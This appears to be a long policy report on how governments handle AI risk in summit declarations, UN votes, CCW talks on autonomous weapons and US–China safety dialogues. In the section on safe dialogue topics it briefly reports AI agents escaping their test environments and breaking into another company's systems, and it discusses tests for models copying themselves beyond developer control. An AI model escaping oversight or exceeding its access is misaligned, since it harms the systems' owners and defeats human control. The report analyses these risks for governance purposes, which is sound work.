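The entries for risk rise from 2021 to 2024 and then fall. Because the texts had different purposes, this pattern alone does not show that governments became bolder for three years and then more cautious. UNESCO's members spent two years writing detailed guidance for national law. Britain wanted a short statement of concern about the most advanced models, while France had to cover work, culture and the environment as well. The Geneva co-chairs were only recording what was discussed.

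The Bletchley and Paris texts make the fairest pair. Both came from the same series of summits, fifteen months apart, and China signed both.

On the four kinds of caution, the declaration signed at Bletchley Park was open about the danger, fairly firm in its wording for a declaration of this kind, weak in its promises and selective in its membership. The signatories wrote that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and they mentioned "unintended issues of control". They left out military AI, which was outside the summit's scope. They used the word "resolve", which expresses an intention to act, but added that countries' approaches might differ. They promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home and meet again, and nobody would check whether they had done so. Britain invited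 a limited group of countries that included China, but left China out of the next day's agreement on testing.

The signatories in Paris avoided more. By February 2025 they had the first International AI Safety Report, which discussed loss of control at length, so they knew about the subject, but their statement omits it and contains no warning of catastrophic harm. The statement does cover energy use and jobs, which the Bletchley signatories had hardly touched. Its wording on safety is softer. The governments praised the two earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary pledges that companies had made there, but did not add to them.

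The promises made in Paris are harder to rank. The signatories backed a platform for AI in the public interest and joint work with the International Energy Agency on AI's electricity use, both more concrete than most of what Bletchley produced. But they promised nothing comparable on extreme risks and did not adopt the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work out. France was more open about who could take part, and about twice as many countries and organisations signed as at Bletchley. The United States and Britain refused to sign, but this does not count as restriction because France had not excluded them. Compared with Bletchley, the Paris text was therefore more cautious about extreme risk in its scope, wording and promises, but less cautious about participation.

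### The four kinds of caution since 2021

Governments now avoid the subject of loss of control less in speeches but more in joint texts. The Council has moved from discussing AI in general to holding a meeting on loss of control. Since Seoul, however, governments in the wider forums have agreed on texts that omit that danger or mention it only in general terms. UNESCO's near-silence in 2021 was different, because few diplomats were aware of the issue then.

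Whether the wording has softened is the hardest of the four questions to answer. UNESCO's "should" is normal in a recommendation, and a weaker verb in another kind of document may reflect the type of document more than its drafters' caution. The Bletchley and Paris statements, however, are the same kind of document, and the wording on safety did soften between them. The statement that Slovenia arranged in December 2025 also suggests softening, although it has no earlier version for comparison.

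The strongest promise came from Seoul, where ministers set themselves a task and a deadline. The later texts in the table contain nothing similar. The commitments were weak to begin with, since none of the six texts was binding and only UNESCO asked its members to report on what they had done. The decline is also limited to these forums, as the Council of Europe's binding treaty dates from the same year as the Seoul summit.

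The fourth kind, restricting who takes part, has become rarer in the large meetings. Bletchley had 28 countries and the EU, while 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. But a network of ten members still does much of the detailed work on testing. A developing country is therefore more likely than in 2023 to attend the meetings that produce declarations, but still unlikely to be present when experts decide how to test a model.

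The texts from the summits and the Geneva meeting mostly named less serious risks as more countries joined. This fits the idea that wide participation weakens agreement, but Donald Trump also returned to office between Seoul and Paris, and hosts with different interests took over the summits. Six texts are too few to separate the effects of these changes. The Council is a partial counterexample to the participation explanation, since it has only fifteen members and has still not agreed on a text about AI.

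### What a proper measurement would need

A researcher who wanted a firmer answer could start with the Council's official records, which give every speech in full, and follow the five permanent members as a fixed group through all four meetings. Two people could read each passage independently, without knowing its date, and record the worst danger the speaker accepts as real, the verb attached to any promise, and whether the speaker offers a deadline or an inspection. Counting the word "AI" would miss these details. If the two readers often disagreed, the categories would be too vague to use. Scoring governments separately from invited guests would keep the Council from seeming more candid merely because France invited Bengio and three chief executives.

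Addressing the ChatGPT problem requires comparing the talks with discussion outside diplomacy. If, for example, warnings about loss of control became ten times as common in parliaments and newspapers but only three times as common in international talks, diplomats fell behind the public discussion even though they mentioned the danger more often. The General Assembly's figures cannot show whether this happened, because they cover only diplomacy.

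Avoidance and softening are difficult to see in a finished text because it doesn't show what was deleted. A researcher would need successive drafts or interviews with the negotiators. For example, the leaked Paris draft already contained almost nothing about extreme risks. A reader who had only the final statement and the list of countries that refused to sign it could easily have blamed the United States for an omission the drafters had already made.

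## Is rivalry the cause? The record of the talks on military AI

Talks on military AI are a better test of the rivalry explanation than the summits. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the same Geneva forum since 2014. Since 2023 they have also voted on the subject every year in New York, and the UN publishes each country's vote.

If rivalry causes caution, governments should be more guarded about military AI than about civilian AI, because an advantage matters most in weapons. They should refuse together with their allies and against their rivals. They should have become more guarded after 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the United States imposed its first chip controls. When they refuse, they should cite national security.

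### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties, now 128 states, can add rules for new weapons by agreeing on a protocol. They decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Human Rights Watch (2025), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations on such a treaty.

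The veto covers procedure as well as results. Delegates can't formally begin until they have adopted an agenda, so a government that objects to who is attending can stop a meeting without discussing weapons.

At the parties' five-yearly Review Conference in December 2021, the Red Cross and several campaign groups pressed for rules on autonomous weapons, but the states agreed only to go on talking. According to Newstes.ru's summary of a Reuters report, sources at the talks said that Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a new treaty. The conference took place two months before the invasion of Ukraine and ten months before the chip controls. The subject was already practical, since a UN report that March had described a first attack by autonomous drones, in Libya.

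Russia began using procedure more aggressively after the invasion. In March 2022 it objected to the agenda of the convention's expert group, and delegates spent part of the session in informal meetings. In November 2023 it objected to the participation of observers, who include the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups. The parties then held their whole annual meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will called this unprecedented in its report *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

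*CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes the same thing happening a year later, and notes that Russia had tried to limit campaigners' participation before, in this forum and others. In 2025 the parties cut a three-day meeting to one day and skipped the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025). The meeting's Ugandan president had accepted the nomination on the understanding that it would be short.

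### What the experts agreed

The expert group kept working throughout. In November 2023 the parties, Russia included, had told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising.

Much of the argument concerned what counts as an autonomous weapon. The chair's draft described a system that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention, and in September 2025 delegates argued over whether to add the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) described a system that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. The added word narrows the description by excluding weapons that need a soldier to identify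 the target first.

In September 2026 the chair also said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore couldn't exempt a weapon by calling it defensive. He said the wording still covers a system that chooses its own targets from a general class, such as tanks, but may not cover one that attacks a particular formation that the attack's planners chose beforehand. The United Nations published his remarks in an automatic transcript, which is not an official record.

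The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, the report requires control and human judgement over the weapons, calls for people to be able to understand their effects, and covers risk reduction and accountability. The chair called it "a monumental result".

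Austria, which wants a treaty, was more critical. Its delegate said a few countries had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been cut. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that each "must" in it restated duties a country already had, and said the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

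The diplomats kept the strong verb, but some attached an interpretation that removed most of its force, which is one way states soften a text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia halted the next Review Conference before noon on its opening day, 16 November 2026, by again objecting to observers taking part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block proceedings alone.

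The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Procedural disputes had kept them from reviewing how well countries were applying the convention's existing rules.

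Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding document, while campaigners and the Red Cross asked for one year of work towards a binding one. The resulting compromise favours the opponents, because the experts must work by consensus and the opponents can therefore block a protocol again in 2028.

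WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at once, but the proposal failed. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* cites one diplomat as saying that the military powers had put up many obstacles but a protocol was still possible.

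### The votes in New York

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so its votes are a better guide to what most governments want. Members vote on each resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then again in the full Assembly. The United Nations reported the committee's count for 2023, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported the next two in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). For the full Assembly, Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the first two counts, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the third.

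| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | States against in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | No vote by late November | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

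The majority has hardly changed in size, but its demands have grown. In 2023 the sponsors wanted little more than a report from the secretary-general. In 2024 they obtained a separate meeting in New York, which 96 countries attended the following May. The 2025 resolution called on the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, and the 2026 resolution called for the negotiations themselves.

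The United States did change its vote. It supported the resolution in 2023, when China, Israel and Iran abstained, according to nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*. It has voted against since 2025. The resolution's stronger demands do not seem to explain the change, because in December 2025 the United States also opposed a milder resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. The milder resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, North Korea, Israel and Russia also opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

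On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The votes against came from Britain, France, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The three Western powers had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They evidently accepted the principle and objected to something else, perhaps the Assembly's right to make demands about their arsenals.

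### The summits on responsible military AI

Some governments also created a forum without a veto. The Netherlands, with South Korea, held the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain in The Hague in February 2023, and did not invite Russia. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short, non-binding call to action. Israel attended but did not endorse it.

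At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35, while the United States and China declined.

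The United States had also presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the meeting in The Hague. Governments that endorse it make non-binding commitments to check that their weapons comply with international law, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the American drafters removed that provision before other countries joined in November 2023. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

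### Are governments more guarded about weapons?

States have promised less on military AI than on civilian AI. The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI leaves out national defence, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the civilian declaration in New Delhi but declined the military one in A Coruña. The military subject may not be the only reason, however, because the New Delhi text made no concrete commitments and the A Coruña text was more specific than its two predecessors.

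Governments also keep military AI out of civilian meetings such as the UN's Global Dialogue. They left it out of the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, though the Security Council had discussed it at length the day before, according to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025).

But military powers seem willing to discuss autonomous weapons in detail as long as they can veto the result. The Geneva experts argued over single words for three years and wrote a text far more detailed than the statements from Paris or New Delhi. In September 2026, Russia told the other parties that the convention was the best platform for the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be "counterproductive".

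### Do they refuse together with their allies?

The record mostly contradicts the idea that rivalry is the cause. In 2021 the United States and Russia both doubted the need for a treaty, and in 2025 and 2026 the United States voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea. The United States was the only NATO member to vote against the 2026 resolution, and Belgium, another member, helped to propose immediate negotiations in Geneva. India, which works closely with the United States on technology and has long bought Russian arms, voted against the first resolution, which the United States supported.

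The European position is harder to establish. IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting in The Guardian, lists both among the countries that opposed a binding law, together with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. The two reports can't both be right about France and Germany. The Antena 3 article also says European and NATO states had expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, though a government can be open to a protocol and still prefer something weaker.

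Alliances do affect which countries endorse a text when a rival power sponsors it. In The Hague, China endorsed the Dutch and South Korean call to action but not the American declaration presented at the same meeting, though both were voluntary.

Rival countries can also vote the same way because they distrust each other. If the United States and Russia each believed that the other would use autonomous drones whatever it signed, both would reject a ban. The votes therefore count against the idea that countries divide into blocs, but they don't rule out an arms race as the cause.

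China does not fit that version well either. It has as much reason as anyone to fear falling behind the United States, yet it abstained in 2023 and 2026, and Antena 3 lists it among the countries open to a new protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China may risk little by sounding open while Russia and the United States do the blocking, or it may expect a definition narrow enough to exclude the weapons it wants.

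### What reasons do they give?

The refusing states seldom mention national security in public. Russia objected to the 2023 resolution, saying it would undermine the expert group in Geneva. In September 2026 its delegate argued that existing international law already covers weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Türkiye's reservations were mostly legal, though it also insisted that the report should not oblige countries to share source code or training data. American officials say they prefer guidelines to a treaty, which fits Kratsios's general objection to global governance of AI.

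The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and would save lives if it distinguished soldiers from civilians better than frightened conscripts do. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, replies that current systems interpret context poorly and are very likely to misidentify targets. For example, software has difficulty identifying a farmer carrying a tool near a trench, whom a person would easily recognize. The Red Cross therefore wants to ban only autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest.

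The lack of stated security reasons is weak evidence against the rivalry explanation. A diplomat who said "we want these weapons because our enemy will have them" would strengthen the case for a treaty that bound the enemy too, so a legal argument is safer. Some campaigners think Russia's procedural objections also hid a wish to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

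Russia was open about its quarrel with some of the observers, and its representative accused the European Union of "politically motivated statements". A Russian-language working paper that the United Nations (2025) published in connection with another part of the convention proposed that each non-state observer speak once, after the states had finished, and in a strictly non-politicised way. The war in Ukraine is a plausible explanation for restrictions on who may speak, but a poorer one for Russia's opposition to a treaty, which Russia had expressed before the invasion.

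### Usefulness, procedure and changes of government

A simpler explanation of the refusals is that the weapons are useful. An enemy can stop a drone that depends on a radio link by jamming the signal, so armies would want drones that can finish an attack by themselves, whether or not their opponent was a great power. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that in his country's conflict with India in May 2025, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another for the first time.

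Usefulness explains the positions of Israel, Russia and the United States well, since all three make advanced weapons and expect to use them. It explains Belarus's vote less well, which probably reflects the country's dependence on Moscow. Ukraine is also an exception. Few countries have more use for drones that resist jamming, yet Ukraine endorsed the Spanish principles, and Antena 3 lists it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine also depends on the goodwill of European governments that want rules.

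Experts and activists disagree about how close armies are to using such weapons. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, although AI already helps people find targets in Ukraine and Gaza. Activists say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few places.

Procedure explains the gap between what most countries want and what they obtain. In October 2026, 163 states voted in New York for negotiations, but a month later the parties in Geneva could not agree to begin them. Campaigners' counts show that more states in the Geneva forum have also become willing to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 were, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A forum with this membership and this rule would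 probably have produced weak results in calmer times too, and Human Rights Watch identified no substantive outcome between 2014 and the spring of 2025.

But the rule doesn't explain why anyone objects. Supporters of a treaty could leave the talks and negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008, and some observers and former officers already recommend preparing for this. The resulting treaty would have firmer rules, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

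Changes of government explain the American votes better than anything else. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* links the new US voting record in 2025 to Trump's re-election. The Biden administration had supported the first resolution and endorsed the summit texts in The Hague and Seoul. The Trump administration opposed or declined to endorse the texts that followed, just as it had refused to sign the civilian statement in Paris.

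However, neither administration supported a treaty. Biden's officials doubted the need for one in December 2021 and still opposed a mandate to negotiate one in 2024. In 2025, the United States also became less willing to support voluntary texts.

Russia and the United States also behaved differently in Geneva in 2026, though both opposed binding rules. According to Antena 3, diplomats involved in the talks said the Russians obstructed deliberately and in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept.

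### How much the timing can show

Some kinds of caution increased after 2022. Russia's obstruction became regular, China stopped endorsing the military summits' texts in 2024, and the United States stopped in 2026. But China endorsed the call to action in The Hague four months after the first chip controls. A year after the invasion of Ukraine, the great powers were less divided over voluntary texts than they are now, so if the events of 2022 drove them apart, they did so slowly.

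Comparing the talks before and after the invasion of Ukraine is also a poor test of whether rivalry is the cause, because the invasion both made Russia and the West more hostile to each other and let every army see daily what drones can do. A government that hardened its position in 2023 might have been responding to either. ChatGPT appeared in the same year as the invasion and the chip controls, and Trump's return came before the sharpest changes in the American position. With one annual vote, three summits and two Review Conferences since 2021, there are too few observations to separate these causes.

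The two Review Conferences offer the best comparison because they had the same rule, nearly the same membership and some of the same objectors. In 2021 the parties agreed to continue their discussions. In 2026, after nearly five years of war in Europe, they agreed to develop an instrument within two years and had a detailed text to start from. The Red Cross called both results a missed opportunity, but the 2026 commitment was slightly firmer. If rivalry alone had determined the results, it should have been weaker.

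## Which subjects rival states can still discuss

Hostile governments can discuss some dangerous subjects in detail when each has a veto, as they did with autonomous weapons. But a veto doesn't stop a government from giving away information during the discussion. Researchers have therefore looked for subjects that the United States and China could discuss at an acceptable risk. They essentially ask whether discussing a subject would reduce a shared danger by more than it would help a rival or expose secrets.

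Rival states had a precedent for sharing safety technology before AI. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons.

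AI is a harder case because the knowledge that makes a system safer often also makes it more useful. Each government also has to apply the test for itself, and a subject is suitable for talks only if it passes for both. Their answers may differ, because a country that is ahead will worry about giving away its methods, while one that is behind may worry more about showing which of its systems are weak.

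### Two kinds of capability leakage

Capability leakage occurs when information shared in a dialogue helps a rival build dangerous systems or reveals what one's own side can do. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brief on unofficial talks, treats these as separate risks. The first, "proliferation", is the spread of information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. The second, "unintended capabilities disclosure", occurs when information about the level of a country's or a developer's capabilities gets out against the government's wishes.

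Their example of proliferation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The technique reduces some dangers by making a model easier to steer, but this also makes the model more useful to an army or a team of hackers. An American researcher who explained an unpublished improvement to a Chinese colleague would pass on both benefits.

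Participants can also disclose information indirectly. If one mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that the models nearly have it. Someone who keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons can create the same impression, rightly or wrongly. Guest and Williams fear that a rival could use such hints to prepare a countermeasure or attack a weak point. It might also act more boldly if it were more certain of what it faced.

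They are less certain that disclosure would speed up a race to build more powerful AI. In one formal model they cite, more information about competitors increases the danger, but in a later one it does so only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Accurate information could calm a government that overestimates its rival, but nobody can know beforehand whether a leak will correct an overestimate or an underestimate.

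### The topics that Guest and Williams judged safe

Guest and Williams think participants can discuss many subjects if they keep to public information. For example, participants can compare how developers assess risks before releasing a model, or how countries regulate AI. In 2024 China relied mainly on a single national regulator, while the United States and Britain divided the work among several. Each side could learn from the other's experience even though their political aims differ. Participants can also discuss which dangers need international rules, what "red lines" developers should never cross, and how an AI accident might become a catastrophe.

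Rival states can also discuss how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to other countries or to criminals, as long as they leave out the details of the defences. Americans and Chinese can discuss when researchers should hold back a publication, because knowing the policy doesn't help anyone get around it. They should not explain exactly how a company protects its model weights, since the listener might be working for someone who wants to steal them.

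Three technical subjects are fairly safe in their view because progress in them does little to make an individual system more capable:

- Multi-agent safety means keeping AI systems safe when they interact. Simple algorithms have already caused harm in this way, in the "flash crash" on financial markets in 2010, and neither country can solve the problem alone if its systems deal with the other's.
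- Power aversion means stopping a system from acquiring money or influence that it was never meant to have.
- Anomaly detection means noticing when a system behaves unusually, which may be the first sign of an accident or of misuse.

Some tests of dangerous AI abilities look for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, and others look for evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server that its developer does not control. Testers usually have to work to draw out a model's full abilities, so explaining how to test for an offensive ability partly explains how to obtain it. Guest and Williams therefore recommend sharing technical details only about evasive abilities. They found it hard to imagine how one country could use a model's escape from its overseers as a weapon against another.

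That view was reasonable in May 2024, but the attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to defend, because the agents escaped their test environments and broke into another company's systems in the same operation. The distinction between evasive and offensive tests still works well for biology but poorly for computer networks, where an agent may use much the same skills to get out of one system as to get into another. Guest and Williams did acknowledge that tests of whether a model can act independently might help people build better agents for any purpose.

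The paper's test also leaves out benefits, so it doesn't establish how much leakage a government should accept in return for a given reduction in danger. The paper doesn't consider spying on the people who attend, either. Participants can discuss the topics on its list without saying much they shouldn't, but those topics may not be worth a government's time.

### Four areas of research compared

Bucknall and colleagues consider joint work between rivals as well as conversation. They distinguish coordination, in which countries agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Collaboration creates more risks, and the paper describes four. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, or help a rival more than one's own side. It could expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid. It could also give a hostile partner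 a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The researchers then rated four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
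| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms, which are ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers that run it, did well because checking a claim usually requires less information than investigating from scratch. For example, a verifier checking a company's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset doesn't have to find out everything about the training data. Countries can agree in advance on which facts to check, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty let one another photograph their territory from aircraft, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

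Verification still carries some risk. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also notice how the owner guards the building, and a government that helps design the checking tool might leave itself a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing the tools in public and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Rivals have worked together on verification methods before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union conducted a Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear testing, which helped their arms control talks.

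Rival states can agree to research verification methods much more easily than they can agree to be inspected. Chatham House's argument that China could not let outsiders examine confidential model weights is an objection to inspection. Chinese and American engineers could still work out how a company might prove how much computing power it had used, without either government promising to allow inspections. The research would reduce the danger only if governments later adopted its results, but without it they would have no reliable method to adopt.

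Shared protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as what a developer should do before releasing a model or what counts as an AI incident. They received the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an incident, which Bengio wanted, would be a useful start. Both countries can also work from the safety commitments that leading Chinese developers have signed and a government-linked institute published, and from the safety frameworks that several Western companies have written.

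However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that negotiators may politicise protocols more than the other three areas, because protocols turn technical knowledge into rules. States and companies have often used standard-setting to favour their own products. The subjects with the least sensitive information to leak may therefore be the easiest to dispute, since people can argue about them without secret knowledge.

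Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that safety researchers use, did worse because it has so many other uses. A shared computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a more capable model. Simple testing software carries much less risk, and Britain and Singapore have already released some for anyone to use.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do, did worse mainly because the techniques that bring out a model's best performance can also improve the model. Asking a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A malicious developer could also use a numerical test of a dangerous ability to measure its progress.

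These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they depend on how narrowly one defines each area. Verification looks safe partly because the paper assumes that partners would avoid the sensitive parts of verification work. The same assumption would improve the rating for evaluations, since tests for false or biased answers reveal few secrets. Bucknall and colleagues recognise this and do not advise governments to avoid the two riskier areas. They did not investigate how beneficial cooperation would be in each area, so, like Guest and Williams, they address only its downsides.

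### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Both governments must also share enough concern about a subject to want to discuss it. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents and company texts on AI. They compared the risks each side recognised and how it proposed to govern them, and distinguished strong from moderate overlap.

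In their documents, both countries expressed concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. They also agreed that many kinds of organisation should take part in governance, and that AI itself could improve safety. These points are broad enough that officials could agree on them while disagreeing about almost any actual rule.

The researchers suggested different kinds of talks for different subjects. They thought the two governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep dangerous AI from non-state actors, such as terrorists. Governments and companies could work on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Industry groups could include Chinese companies in work on content provenance, the record of where an image or text came from. Unofficial talks could cover newer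 ideas.

Their first recommendation appears to conflict with the advice of Guest and Williams, who considered tests of offensive capabilities too sensitive to discuss in technical detail. The advice differs largely because Guest and Williams were writing about experts who might reveal something their government wanted to keep quiet, whereas officials can agree beforehand on what they may disclose. Officials can still misjudge what a rival will learn, but they have the authority to take that risk.

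The study covers less of what the two countries disagree about because it deliberately left out subjects that were too sensitive or closely tied to existing tensions. It appeared on the day Trump returned to office, so its American documents predate his second term, and his administration may no longer accept everything in them. Published policies are better evidence of what a government was once willing to say than of what it will now discuss with a rival.

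### Kimmel's poll of people who have taken part in talks

In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a poll of seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between the governments would make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks can fail. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

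Both groups broadly thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought little of it was feasible. They put only two topics above 50 per cent feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement under Biden, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

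Open-source software passes the test in principle but is still a difficult subject. Banks and hospitals in both countries may run the same program, so repairing it protects both. But until someone repairs a newly discovered weakness, attackers can exploit it, so whoever reports it to a rival has to trust the rival not to use it. Kimmel notes that a statement of principles might help but that the work itself would require close cooperation.

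When he combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, the risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. He thinks the first three ranked high because experts can discuss them in technical terms and because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. He proposes a working group that would start with inexpensive exchanges of information and try closer cooperation later.

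The poll is too small to support a precise ranking. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. Kimmel also found the former officials through his professional contacts, and the other participants through contacts and referrals. People who have sat through failed negotiations may be too pessimistic, and people who give their time to unofficial talks presumably believe that talking helps. The gap between the groups is interesting mainly because it may reflect these different outlooks, and neither group's figure is a reliable estimate of the real chance of success.

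The former officials have some reasons for pessimism that are unrelated to leakage. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks with the United States on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal commercial secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. Talks on AI and biological weapons could likewise end because of a dispute over Taiwan, or produce an unenforceable promise.

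States may also have too few suitable people to hold the discussion. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has a structure that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security, and a grasp of industrial policy. A diplomat may know what the government wants to keep secret but not which technical detail would reveal it, and an engineer may have the opposite problem.

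### What Chinese experts want to discuss

Kimmel did not poll Chinese officials, and most of the researchers on the other studies work at Western institutions. Statements by Chinese scholars are therefore a useful check, although the scholars do not speak for their government. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views that several of them published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

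Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted narrow talks where interests overlap. Her suggestions included exchanges on safety evaluation, dialogue on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She also worried that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A short telephone call could reduce that danger without either country revealing much. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to build on the existing agreement about human control of nuclear weapons, but thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

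These proposals are close to the American and British ones, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging incident reports, evaluation methods and experience of adversarial testing only if the exchange was mutual. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. If American officials asked detailed questions about Chinese models but answered none about their own, Beijing would find the subject unacceptable even if Washington was willing to discuss it.

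### A worked example: tests for help with biological weapons

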